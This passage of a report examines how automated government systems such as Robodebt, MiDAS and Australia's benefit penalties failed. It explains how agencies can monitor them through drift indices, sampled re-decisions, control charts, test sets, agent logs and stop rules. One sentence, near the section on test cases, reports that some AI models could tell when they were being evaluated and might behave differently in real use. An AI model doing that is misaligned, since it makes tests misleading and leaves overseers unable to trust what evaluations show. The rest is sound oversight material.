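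Cooke lists seven other errors in the report and doesn't attribute any of them to AI. For example, the police wrote that 5,000 officers had dealt with disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. He concludes that confirmation bias shaped the police's case. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, so nobody had properly validated it.

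The Sunday Times questioned the report's accuracy on 23 November, after speaking to the Dutch police. It took longer to trace the invented match to AI. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that his force had not used AI for the report. He then wrote to the committee that he had learned otherwise on a Friday afternoon, while the force was preparing for the inspection (PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*). That was in early January, about 11 weeks after the report. Anyone could have found the error by checking West Ham's results, but only someone who knew about the search could explain where the match came from.

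Guildford apologised, and the Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). By March 2026 the force had suspended the AI tool and an official review was under way.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

In the fifth case, the law changed but the software did not. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The employment department sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties.

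Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they found that the person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. For a cancellation, the official recorded the failure and the software then cancelled the payment. On 8 April 2022, "must" in the law became "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. They didn't, and the software kept cancelling payments as soon as they recorded a failure. Each cancellation cost the job seeker at least four weeks of income.

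The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) details how two agencies overlooked the consequences of removing the word "must". The department's policy team thought its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia noticed the removal in a draft in April 2021 and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that it didn't intend any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

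Later quality checks missed the fault because both agencies assumed the automation was lawful. The department tested whether the code matched its own business rules, but the Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the code with the law. Job seekers were even less likely to spot the fault, because they might really have missed an appointment without a good excuse, and they would have had to know that an official was supposed to make one more decision.

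Outside lawyers raised the issue in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received draft advice in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July. It made no announcement, and didn't tell the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether the department should have acted in September 2023, but said the department knew enough to act immediately once it had the March draft.

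By then, 985 unlawful cancellations had affected 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of those people were First Nations Australians, who made up about 16% of people using the employment service. By December 2025, 604 people had received compensation averaging about A$1,445. The Ombudsman criticised the process because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused.

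The secretary of DEWR, the employment department, says in Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that these cancellations will stay paused until early 2027 while the department makes sure people are involved in the decisions. Two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year before the pause, under the cancellation rules that returned that day. In 2022 Parliament also ordered the department to adopt a set of digital protections for job seekers, but the department's latest update still describes them as a draft.

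### The delays compared

In the table, a fault counts as discovered when someone outside the operating team first raised it in a way the agency could hardly miss. Officials may have known earlier, as the legal warnings about Robodebt suggest. The MiDAS dates are rough because they depend on when the television reports began.

| Case | Fault began | Signal that revealed it | Delay before discovery | Further delay before action | Kind of fault |
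|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Public criticism, then tribunal appeals; litigation ended it | About 17 months | About 35 months, until averaging stopped | At launch |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Journalists and appeals; audits later measured it | About 18 months | About 4 months, until automatic fraud findings stopped | At launch |
| MyCity | Autumn 2023 | Journalists' tests | About 5 months | About 22 months, until the mayor decided to close it | Probably at launch |
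| West Midlands Police | October 2025 | A newspaper questioned the report; preparing for an inspection exposed the AI source | About 11 weeks for the AI source | Up to 8 weeks, until the force suspended the tool | Known weakness of the tool, in a risky use |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | April 2022 | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | About 17 months | About 10 months, until cancellations paused | Later change in the law |

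For Robodebt and MyCity, most of the delay came after discovery, so earlier detection would have helped the people affected only if somebody had been willing to act on it. The table shows no case in which a staff warning was the decisive signal, although staff had raised concerns about Robodebt and the 2022 amendment. The people who received these warnings could dismiss them without telling anyone outside.

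### What monitoring for change would have caught

Robodebt would have passed any test that compared it with its own past, because the department was averaging incomes in 2019 just as it had in 2015. The same is true of MiDAS, which averaged wages. To find a fault like this, somebody has to compare the results with the facts. For example, they could take 100 debts, obtain the payslips and recalculate each debt, which would reveal a wrong formula however long it had been in use.

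The fault in the Australian penalties did arise after launch, but monitoring the software would still have missed it, because only the law had changed. The agencies needed to reassess the system whenever the relevant law changed, and to have someone compare the new wording with the code. Services Australia's question in 2021 came close to this, but it failed because the department answered by describing what it intended, and nobody checked what the amendment required.

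Before launching the MyCity chatbot, the city could have written questions about its own business rules, had its lawyers answer them, and compared their answers with the chatbot's. In the West Midlands, tests of Copilot might have shown that it sometimes invents facts, but not that someone had put one of its answers into a report on public safety. That risk came from how the police force used the tool, and properly checking the report's sources would have reduced it.

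The kind of fault also determines how much an agency has to correct. If a March update made the case-file assistant worse, the benefits office can go back to the February version and reopen the decisions made since the update. A system that was wrong at launch has no good version to go back to, and every decision made with it is in doubt. Michigan was still re-examining old fraud findings almost two years after it stopped issuing them automatically.

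### Faults that never become known

These five cases can't show how long a typical fault lasts, because they became public only after something had gone badly wrong. Suppose 100 faults arise in a government's systems. Testers find 50 within a week, staff quietly fix another 30 within months, five lead to public inquiries after three years, and nobody ever finds the remaining 15. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that faults usually last three years, which is far too long for the 80 caught early and too short for the 15 never found.

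The real proportions are unknown, but the Ombudsman's timeline for the Australian penalties lists five smaller IT errors besides the unlawful cancellations. The department found one of them in May 2024, when analysts compared the system with its rules. Since the launch in July 2018, the software had been moving some people into the penalty stage before they had completed a required assessment. This error affected 88 people and lasted almost six years, longer than Robodebt, but it would probably never have made the news by itself. Another error, which affected 73 people, came from the fixes for two earlier ones. Regular checks revealed it in February 2024.

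In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the same system and couldn't give any assurance that its decisions were sound. It found that flaws in the original design and later changes had both harmed job seekers. We can't infer from one troubled system how many faults others contain, especially as several teams were examining this one closely. But most of these errors were found because someone looked for them.

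Faults that benefit the people they affect may be the hardest to find. Michigan's claimants had no reason to report the gap in the state's pandemic programming, which spared some of them fraud penalties they should have received. The gap appears in the agency's reply to state auditors, who had checked what happened in a sample of cases.

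## What measurements can show that a system has changed?

A benefits office can see within a day that it is receiving different claims, but it may need months to find out whether its decisions have got worse. The fastest measurements give the weakest evidence. The table lists four kinds of measurement, from weakest to strongest evidence, using the office's fraud model as an example.

| Measurement | Example | What a change in it shows | How soon |
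|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More claims from people with irregular pay | The claimants or the data are different | The same day |
| Outputs | More claims with high fraud scores | The system is sorting people differently | The same day |
| Recorded outcomes | Fewer investigations find fraud | Results are different in the cases that somebody followed up | Months |
| Independent re-decisions | A second official, working from the evidence, disagrees more often | The decisions are worse | Weeks, for as many cases as the office can afford |

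Re-decisions can also reveal a fault that was there at launch, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves.

### Changes in claims and scores

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, and they check regularly whether today's customers still resemble the ones in the model's original data. The measure they use most is the *population stability index* (PSI), according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. An analyst divides people into groups, works out each group's share of the total then and now, and adds up:

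*PSI* = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds to the total whether its share grows or shrinks, and the index is zero only if every share stays the same.

Suppose the fraud model put 50% of claims in its low-risk band at launch, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high band. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

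| Risk band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new/old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change, though *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The office's index of 0.063 would therefore count as no substantial change, even though the highest band has grown by half. If the office handles 60,000 claims a year and investigates every claim in that band, it now investigates 6,000 more people a year. The index would not reach 0.1 until the high band had grown from 20% to about 33% of claims, with the whole increase coming from the low band.

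Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that analysts use these thresholds without regard to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. Both rates depend on the number of cases. With three bands and 5,000 claims a month, chance alone would push the index above about 0.001 in only one month in twenty, so 0.063 is certainly a real change. In a small office with 50 claims a month, chance alone would push the index above the 0.1 threshold about one month in twelve. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes an alternative whose thresholds account for sample size.

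With enough data, ordinary significance tests detect changes that are too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank with 100,000 customers whose share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of such a small change. The office has to decide how big a change would matter to claimants, because no formula can determine that.

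Two simpler measures from the same paper would help with that decision, and a manager can understand both without knowing logarithms. One is the largest relative change in any group, which is 50% here because of the high band. The other is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. Here that is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%, so a tenth of the total has moved between bands. The largest relative change exaggerates shifts in tiny groups, since a group that goes from 1% to 2% of claims has doubled. The paper also proposes an index based on effect sizes. It comes to 0.15 for the office, above the suggested threshold of 0.1, so two respectable measures would give conflicting results for the same change.

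These measures don't show why the shares moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that rates people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and is rated riskier, although their finances haven't changed. Similarly, if a benefits office redesigned its claim form, the data could shift without any change in claimants' circumstances.

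A shift in the inputs is also a poor guide to whether the system has got worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that such shifts correlate only weakly with loss of performance, and that engineers rely on them because feedback about real results is late or incomplete. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a change in predictions is visible without knowing the true outcomes, but that it doesn't establish that the predictions are worse. For example, a fraud detection system could be giving more high scores because there is more fraud.

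### What monitoring misses without outcomes

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much an organisation can learn before it knows whether its decisions were right. Solozobov used data on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018 by the American lender Lending Club, training a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults and then running it unchanged on each later year's loans.

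Four monitors compared each year with 2008. Two used the PSI, one on facts about the borrowers and their loans and the other on the model's scores. The other two measured how uncertain the model's predictions were and how its confidence was distributed. None used data on who had defaulted.

Solozobov then damaged copies of the data in three ways. The first copy had random noise added to borrowers' incomes and debts. The second had the same noise, but some outcomes were also swapped, so that borrowers who had repaid appeared as defaulters and vice versa. The third left borrowers' details untouched but had swapped outcomes for 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013. This imitates a change in how the same kinds of people behave.

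The noise raised the PSI for borrowers' details by up to 1.84 and the PSI for scores by up to 0.92. Swapping outcomes didn't change any monitor's results in any year, even when a quarter of the outcomes were wrong. This was certain in advance, because the monitors don't use outcomes and nothing else had changed. The same limit applies to every monitor that uses only inputs and outputs. If the incoming claims look the same, the scores will too, and so will anything calculated from them.

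Such monitors could miss a new law, fraudsters who have learned to imitate honest claims, or a recession that makes honest mistakes more common among people whose forms look the same as last year's.

Even without added damage, the monitors' combined rating reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until 2018, because lending and borrowers had changed. During those years, the rating could not signal a new problem. Solozobov argues that the separate readings still distinguish added damage from natural change, but that required comparing the damaged data with an undamaged copy from the same year, which an office never has. In 2013, two of the four monitors gave slightly lower readings for the noisy data than for the clean data. Solozobov acknowledges that training a model on one year and leaving it unchanged for ten is an extreme test. An office that updated its comparison year would get fewer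 alarms.

Some software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 1,000 claims a 70% chance of fraud, the software estimates that 700 are fraudulent. This works as long as the model's probabilities match the actual fraud rate. If fraud among such claims falls to 40%, the software will still estimate 700 instead of 400. *FMMO* (2026) uses this technique and says its main limitation is that it infers performance from predicted scores without using the true answers.

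### Why recorded outcomes mislead

Offices learn whether some of their decisions were correct from investigations, appeals and complaints, but they learn it late. Solozobov puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for loans. If an office counts successful appeals, its newest decisions will tend to look best because claimants have had the least time to challenge them. The office should compare decisions of the same age, such as this January's decisions after six months with last January's after six months.

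Waiting doesn't help with cases that nobody checks. In the earlier example, the fraud model flagged 320 of 400 fraudulent claims, along with 480 honest ones. Suppose 300 more fraudulent claims arrive, using a trick the model doesn't recognise. The office still records 800 investigations and 320 frauds, a success rate of 40%. But the model now catches 46% of frauds instead of 80%, and misses 380 instead of 80.

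Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as *Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*, where *Y*\* is the truth (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), *Z* is 1 if somebody checked and 0 if nobody did, and *Y* is what the records show. An honest claim and an unchecked fraud both appear as 0. More records of the same kind won't separate them. The paper adds that the person who chooses what to check may know things that are not in the data. If an investigator picks files partly on a hunch, the recorded facts can't fully explain the results.

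Appeals don't capture all errors equally, because claimants choose whether to appeal, and people who receive too much money have little reason to. Suppose an update makes the case-file assistant better at finding doctors' letters but worse at finding payslips. Fewer people lose benefits they are owed, more people get benefits they aren't owed, and appeals fall. The manager would conclude that the update had improved decisions, even if total errors had risen. Many people who are wrongly refused benefits also never appeal, and in Michigan some of the people MiDAS accused never received proper notice that they could appeal.

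An office can correct part of this by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with a model that looks for fraud in requests for early payments, called advances, from new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff receive flagged requests mixed with a random control group, without being told which are which. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection in 2024–25. If that ratio fell close to one, DWP would know that the model was barely helping, even if it still found the same number of frauds.

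DWP also compared how often the model flagged each group with how often those flags were correct. The model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from 35- to 44-year-olds, but it was correct less often for those groups. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, though it was no more likely to be correct about them. DWP decided to retrain the model. The comparison counts a refusal by staff as proof of fraud, so it would miss any bias that staff and the model share.

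### Deciding sampled cases again

The most direct way to measure errors is to pick cases at random and have someone independent decide them again from the evidence. The United States has done this for unemployment benefits since the 1980s. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* requires every state to draw a random sample of payments each week. Investigators check the facts with claimants, employers and others, then work out what the state should have paid. The ten states with the smallest workloads check at least 360 payments a year, and the others check at least 480.

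Since 2001 the states have also sampled 150 refusals a year for each of three reasons: too little past earnings, the way the person left their job, and anything else, such as not being available for work. This sampling can identify wrongly refused claimants who never appealed. Investigators check only whether the reason the state gave was sound. They record what caused each error, who was responsible and at what point the agency detected it. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the American workers' rights group NELP, recommends using these figures to check on a state's improper refusals.

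The *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes reviews of 13,043 randomly chosen benefit claims, or 0.05% of those in payment. Specially trained staff check the papers and usually interview the claimant. The small share hardly affects the precision of the results, which depends almost entirely on the number of claims reviewed. From these reviews, DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that fraud and error led to overpayments of £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending, while official mistakes led to underpayments of £1.2 billion.

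The British sample includes only people receiving a benefit, so it leaves out anyone DWP wrongly refused. DWP publishes the results about seven months after the main period they cover. A change in how DWP counts fraud can also look like a change in the amount of fraud. When a claimant fails to provide evidence and the claim ends, DWP assumes fraud. It recently began to remove that assumption for Universal Credit claimants who return and prove their case, and this alone lowered its fraud estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million. DWP restated the earlier year's estimate so that readers could compare the two years, and any office that changes its marking rules should do the same.

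National samples cover a whole benefit, so an office that wants to know about one assistant or model needs its own sample. It can use the blind second decisions already described for testing reviewers. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which looked at AI that labelled job advertisements as remote or not, gives a reason to keep them blind: human checkers who can see the salary may start calling well-paid jobs remote. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that a claim scored high for fraud may read an untidy form as a dishonest one.

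### How many cases to check

Suppose 2% of the office's decisions were wrong at launch, and the office wants to know if that rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens. If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of cases it needs is roughly:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

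The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% takes about 390 cases. The office would expect about eight errors among them if the rate had not changed and about 16 if it had doubled, and it should raise the alarm at 13.

| Rise to detect | Cases needed | Staff time at one hour a case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | About 120 | 120 hours |
| 2% to 4% | About 390 | 390 hours |
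| 2% to 3% | About 1,400 | 1,400 hours |

Small rises in the error rate take a lot of work to detect. In an office that handles 60,000 claims a year, a rise from 2% to 3% means 600 more wrong decisions a year, but detecting it would take most of one person's working year. The calculation also assumes that the office knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 900 cases at launch and another 900 later, which is a good reason to measure thoroughly before the system goes into use.

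The American samples of refusals show that a modest budget can pay for checks that detect large rises in wrongful refusals but often miss small ones. If a state wrongly refuses 10% of claims for a particular reason, checking 150 refusals gives it an 80% chance of noticing a rise to about 17%. It would probably miss a rise to 12% in any single year.

An office that checks 100 random decisions and finds no errors can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 cases would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. In a system that makes 60,000 decisions a year, that could still mean up to 1,800 wrong ones.

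### Small groups of claimants

An overall sample can miss serious harm to a minority. A sample of 390 will include only about 39 of the tenth of claimants who submit translated documents. If the error rate for this group doubled from 2% to 4%, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.2%, a change the sample has almost no chance of detecting. Even if all 39 decisions were correct, the group's true error rate could be as high as 7%.

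To monitor this group as closely as the whole, the office must check 390 claims from it. It can sample the group more heavily, but then it has to weight the results when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose it finds errors in 4% of 390 claims with translated documents and 2% of 390 other claims. A simple average gives 3%, but translated documents appear in only a tenth of all claims, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%.

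Offices make the same mistake when they mostly check cases that look risky and then report the average. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that this average can be misleading however many cases they check. In its example, the true average is 0.5, but reviewers check every case with a high warning score and very few of the rest, so their average settles near 0.75. Offices can correct for this by recording each case's chance of selection and giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of selection.

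For a group of 200 people a year, no sample is large enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The office could check every case, combine several years, or read a few files closely, which can show why things go wrong but not how often. It should also decide in advance which groups matter most, because testing 20 groups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average even when nothing has changed.

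Sometimes the office doesn't know who belongs to a group. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70% of the claimants its model flagged had given usable answers. So the only characteristic protected by equality law that it analysed was age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. An office that re-decides a sample of cases could ask the people in the sample directly, which is much easier than getting answers from everyone.

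### A running control chart

An office that checks 390 cases once a year could take a year to notice a problem that began the day after the last check. It could instead check 100 cases a month, which would take about three-quarters of a full-time post. It could then plot the results on a *control chart*, a graph of repeated measurements with a limit that normal variation should rarely cross.

If an office checks 100 decisions a month and the normal error rate is 2%, it expects two errors a month. Seven or more would be very unusual, so it might set the limit at seven. But if the error rate doubled to 4%, the monthly count would take about nine months on average to reach that limit, because the office would expect only four errors a month.

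A running total makes better use of the same data. Each month the office subtracts three from the number of errors and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. The office raises the alarm when the total reaches five.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 cases | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | **6** |

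No single month reaches seven errors, but the running total raises the alarm in month six. On average, the running total detects a doubling after about five months instead of nine. Either method would give a false alarm only once in 15 years or more. The office could detect a change sooner by lowering the chart's limit, but it would then have to investigate more false alarms.

The running total works best for detecting a lasting rise. If a faulty update causes a week of bad decisions before the supplier fixes it, the monthly sample may include only two or three cases from that week. The office would learn more by checking extra cases right after any change it knows about.

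### Test cases for generative systems

The case-file assistant is harder to measure because its summaries can't be sorted into risk bands. The office can track simple features, such as the average length of a summary or the share of summaries that mention medical evidence. A sudden drop in either is worth investigating, although shorter summaries may be better.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of officials from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, gathered for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that they lacked good sets of cases with known correct answers. A benefits office can build such a set by, for example, choosing 200 old files and having experienced caseworkers list the facts that each summary must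 contain. It can then run the same files through the assistant after every change to the model, the instructions or the law. If the supplier runs the model, the office should also repeat the test at fixed intervals, in case of unannounced changes.

Small differences between two versions are easier to detect when both are tested on the same files than when each is tested on a separate sample. Suppose the new version fails on ten files that the old one summarised correctly, and fixes none of the old version's failures. If the two versions were equally good, all ten differences would favour the old version only about once in a thousand such tests. The office should also run each file several times, because a model's answers vary and an assistant that omits a doctor's letter in one run out of five will pass most single tests.

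People or other models can score the results. A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on each summary needs 50 hours to mark 200 of them. A second language model can compare each summary with the list of required facts in minutes, and could mark thousands of live summaries too. Its mistakes distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose the scoring model catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. If 3% of summaries are really bad, it will fail 4.3%. If the true rate doubles to 6%, it will fail 6.7%, so the office would see a rise of about half. It can correct for this:

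*true rate* = (*share failed* − *share of good ones wrongly failed*) / (*share of bad ones caught* − *share of good ones wrongly failed*)

For the first figure, that is (4.34% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 3%. To find the two rates in the formula, people have to mark a random selection of both the summaries that the scoring model passed and those it failed. *Who Is the Regression About?* criticises the common practice of checking only flagged records, which can't reveal what the AI missed. People need to repeat this marking periodically, because the scoring model may be good at detecting missing letters but bad at detecting wrong dates. A change to the scoring model can also change the results while the assistant stays the same, so the office should keep using the same version and rescore some old summaries whenever it has to replace that version.

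Test sets become less useful over time. A new law can make the listed answers wrong, and the office may start to receive kinds of document that the old files don't contain. Staff who adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes may improve it only on those 200 files. If the files or answers become public, a later model's training data may include them. Replacing the whole set would solve these problems, but the office could no longer compare new results with earlier ones. Instead, it could keep a core of old files whose answers are still correct and, every few months, add 50 chosen at random from recent live cases. Before switching to the new set, it should run both sets on the same version of the assistant. If that version passes 97% of the old files and 93% of the new ones, the four-point drop comes from harder files.

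Even a good test set covers only the cases its designers thought of, and test conditions can differ from real use. Rao and colleagues report that some models have been able to detect when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in normal work. An office therefore also needs to sample summaries from live use.

### Logs of what an agent did

When an agent can write to claimants or suspend payments, the office needs to record more than the agent's final text. It needs a log of the documents the agent opened, the searches it ran, and each action it took in other software, including whether the action succeeded. The log should also record the versions of the model and its instructions, the agent's permissions, and any staff approval.

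With such a log, the office can detect a change before any claimant has suffered much harm. If the agent used to open 95% of the documents in each file before it acted, and opens 80% after an update, the office can see the drop on the first afternoon. It can also count how often the agent asks for documents that are already in the file, or how often staff reverse its actions. These figures don't prove that decisions are worse, since the agent may have learned to skip blank pages, but the office can use them to choose which files to re-decide first.

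Logs are often incomplete. The participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops had trouble keeping them when a system's parts ran in different places. In the benefits office, the supplier may record what the model wrote, the case-management system may record that somebody suspended a claim, and neither record may link the two events. Logs can also expose private information, because a full record of an agent's work on a claim would include the claimant's medical history. The office can reduce both problems by having every program record the claim's case number and by logging a reference to each medical document instead of a copy.

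## How can monitoring lead to a decision?

In month six, the running total of errors at the benefits office crosses its limit, and an analyst emails the figure to her manager. He isn't sure he's allowed to switch off the assistant, because the IT department bought it. Nobody agreed in advance what the office would do if errors crossed the limit. The office has spent £2 million on the assistant, and its caseworkers haven't worked without summaries for two years. The manager asks the analyst to send him next month's figure too.

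If nobody is named to act on a bad result, everyone who sees it can assume that someone else is dealing with it. Lawyers and policy staff made a similar mistake when Australia's penalty law changed. Without an agreed threshold, the manager has to judge the result already knowing how much trouble a bad verdict would cause him. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers the auditor's own tools, has two boards consider whether to suspend or end AI that misses cost, schedule or performance thresholds. But GAO still has to develop the thresholds for judging its AI uses as a group.

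Money already spent makes the decision harder. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warns that this spending can distort an agency's judgement of whether a system works. Stopping the assistant could also harm claimants more than its errors do if the office has no other way to process claims.

### Reassessment triggers

A *reassessment trigger* is an event or measured value, fixed in advance, that requires a body to reassess a system. Australia's federal agencies must respond to events under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, which require them to check and update an assessment after a material change in a use's scope, usage or operation. If caseworkers start sorting claims by summary, the usage has changed, so the agency only has to decide whether the change is material. An agency that had decided a use was outside the policy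 must also reconsider that decision after a material change.

The owner of the use is responsible for the update. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Strategy and oversight* requirements give agencies until mid-December 2026 to name an owner for each use in scope, but set no deadline for the update. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* lets an agency split ownership between its business and technology areas. This brings in more knowledge, but each owner could wait for the other to act, so one of them should make the final decision.

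In *Veterans Affairs*, Harris (2025) told Congress that GAO's framework for AI also lists changes in the law and in a programme's aims as reasons to reassess a system. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, for example, began with a change in the law.

The Australian rules are too new to show whether triggers improve decisions. DWP decided to adjust its fraud model after comparing age groups, which is some evidence that measurements can lead to action. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP's data systems prevent the department from testing for bias by race or gender. A trigger based on differences by race or gender would never go off without that data, so an office should treat missing data as a reason to act too.

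### Approvals that expire

After a trigger is met, a system usually keeps running until somebody decides otherwise. But if its approval has an end date, the system stops unless somebody renews it. The official who approves the case-file assistant could limit it to one team, 20,000 files and 12 months. Before the year ended, the office would have to show her recent error rates and describe how staff now use the summaries.

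Public bodies that let approval for an AI system lapse in this way are hard to find. Australia comes close for high-risk uses. A board or senior executive must receive a review at least every 12 months, and the agency's register must show the dates of the last review and the next one. But the rules don't suspend a system if its review is late. The closest US equivalent is the annual recertification of waivers. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that Homeland Security planned to re-evaluate each of its waivers.

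There are too few examples to tell whether end dates work. An official with 40 renewals due in the same week would probably sign them all, so an agency should spread the dates over the year. It also has to ensure that claimants don't go unpaid because the official is on holiday. It could remind the official 60 days ahead, and switch to its manual procedure if the date passes without a renewal.

### Limits that widen with evidence

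An office can also start with a small, low-risk use and extend it as results come in. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how a British team did this with an AI assistant that answers questions about government services. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. The second pilot gave 641 people access through an app for four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. The team then decided to open the assistant to everyone with the GOV.UK app and to start testing it on the main website later in 2026.

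The first pilot revealed a fault while the assistant still had few users. Some people phrased their questions ambiguously and got no answer, so the team made the assistant ask clarifying questions. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. But the team didn't publish a pass mark in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether an accuracy of 85% would have delayed the release.

In October 2026 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses pilots to refine new ideas before expanding them, but that the department could apply good practice more consistently. The benefits office could begin with simple claims and add medical files only after caseworkers have checked 400 summaries and found serious errors in fewer than 2%. It should narrow the use again if later results are worse.

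### Stop rules and fallbacks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that doesn't perform at an appropriate level. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out how it would do this in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). Any division that missed the April 2026 deadline for safeguards had to stop using the tool until it complied, and the chief AI officer can pause or halt a high-impact use. This power matters because the department's AI governance board need only meet twice a year. The compliance plan doesn't explain how staff would do the work after a tool was stopped.

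The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) recommends that software return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure that an agency has defined in advance, and that people decide how to respond to other failures. It also requires agencies to plan how to keep critical systems operating during disruptions and to test those plans. However, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* page "strongly" recommends that agencies apply the standard but does not require it.

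Stop rules can work, since Veterans Affairs withdrew four high-impact AI uses around the April deadline. But no agency seems to have published a test of how well its staff can do their work without an AI tool.

The benefits office can estimate how far it would fall behind if it stopped using the assistant. Suppose a caseworker needs 40 minutes for a file with the assistant and 60 without it. If the office has just enough staff to handle 1,150 files a week with the assistant, it would handle only about 770 without it, and after four weeks about 1,500 more claimants would be waiting. The manager might prefer to stop the assistant only for medical files, or to borrow staff from another team, but he needs to arrange either option in advance.

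The office can test the fallback by having a tenth of its caseworkers work without the assistant for one day each quarter. Their 24 files would take only about eight extra hours in total. The office would learn whether its estimate of 60 minutes is right and whether new recruits can assess a file by themselves.

### Internal incident reports

Caseworkers notice faults that a sample misses, but the office needs a way to collect what they notice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, already had a system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA staff also had two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Inspectors searched the reports for any mention of AI and found none, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat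 Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

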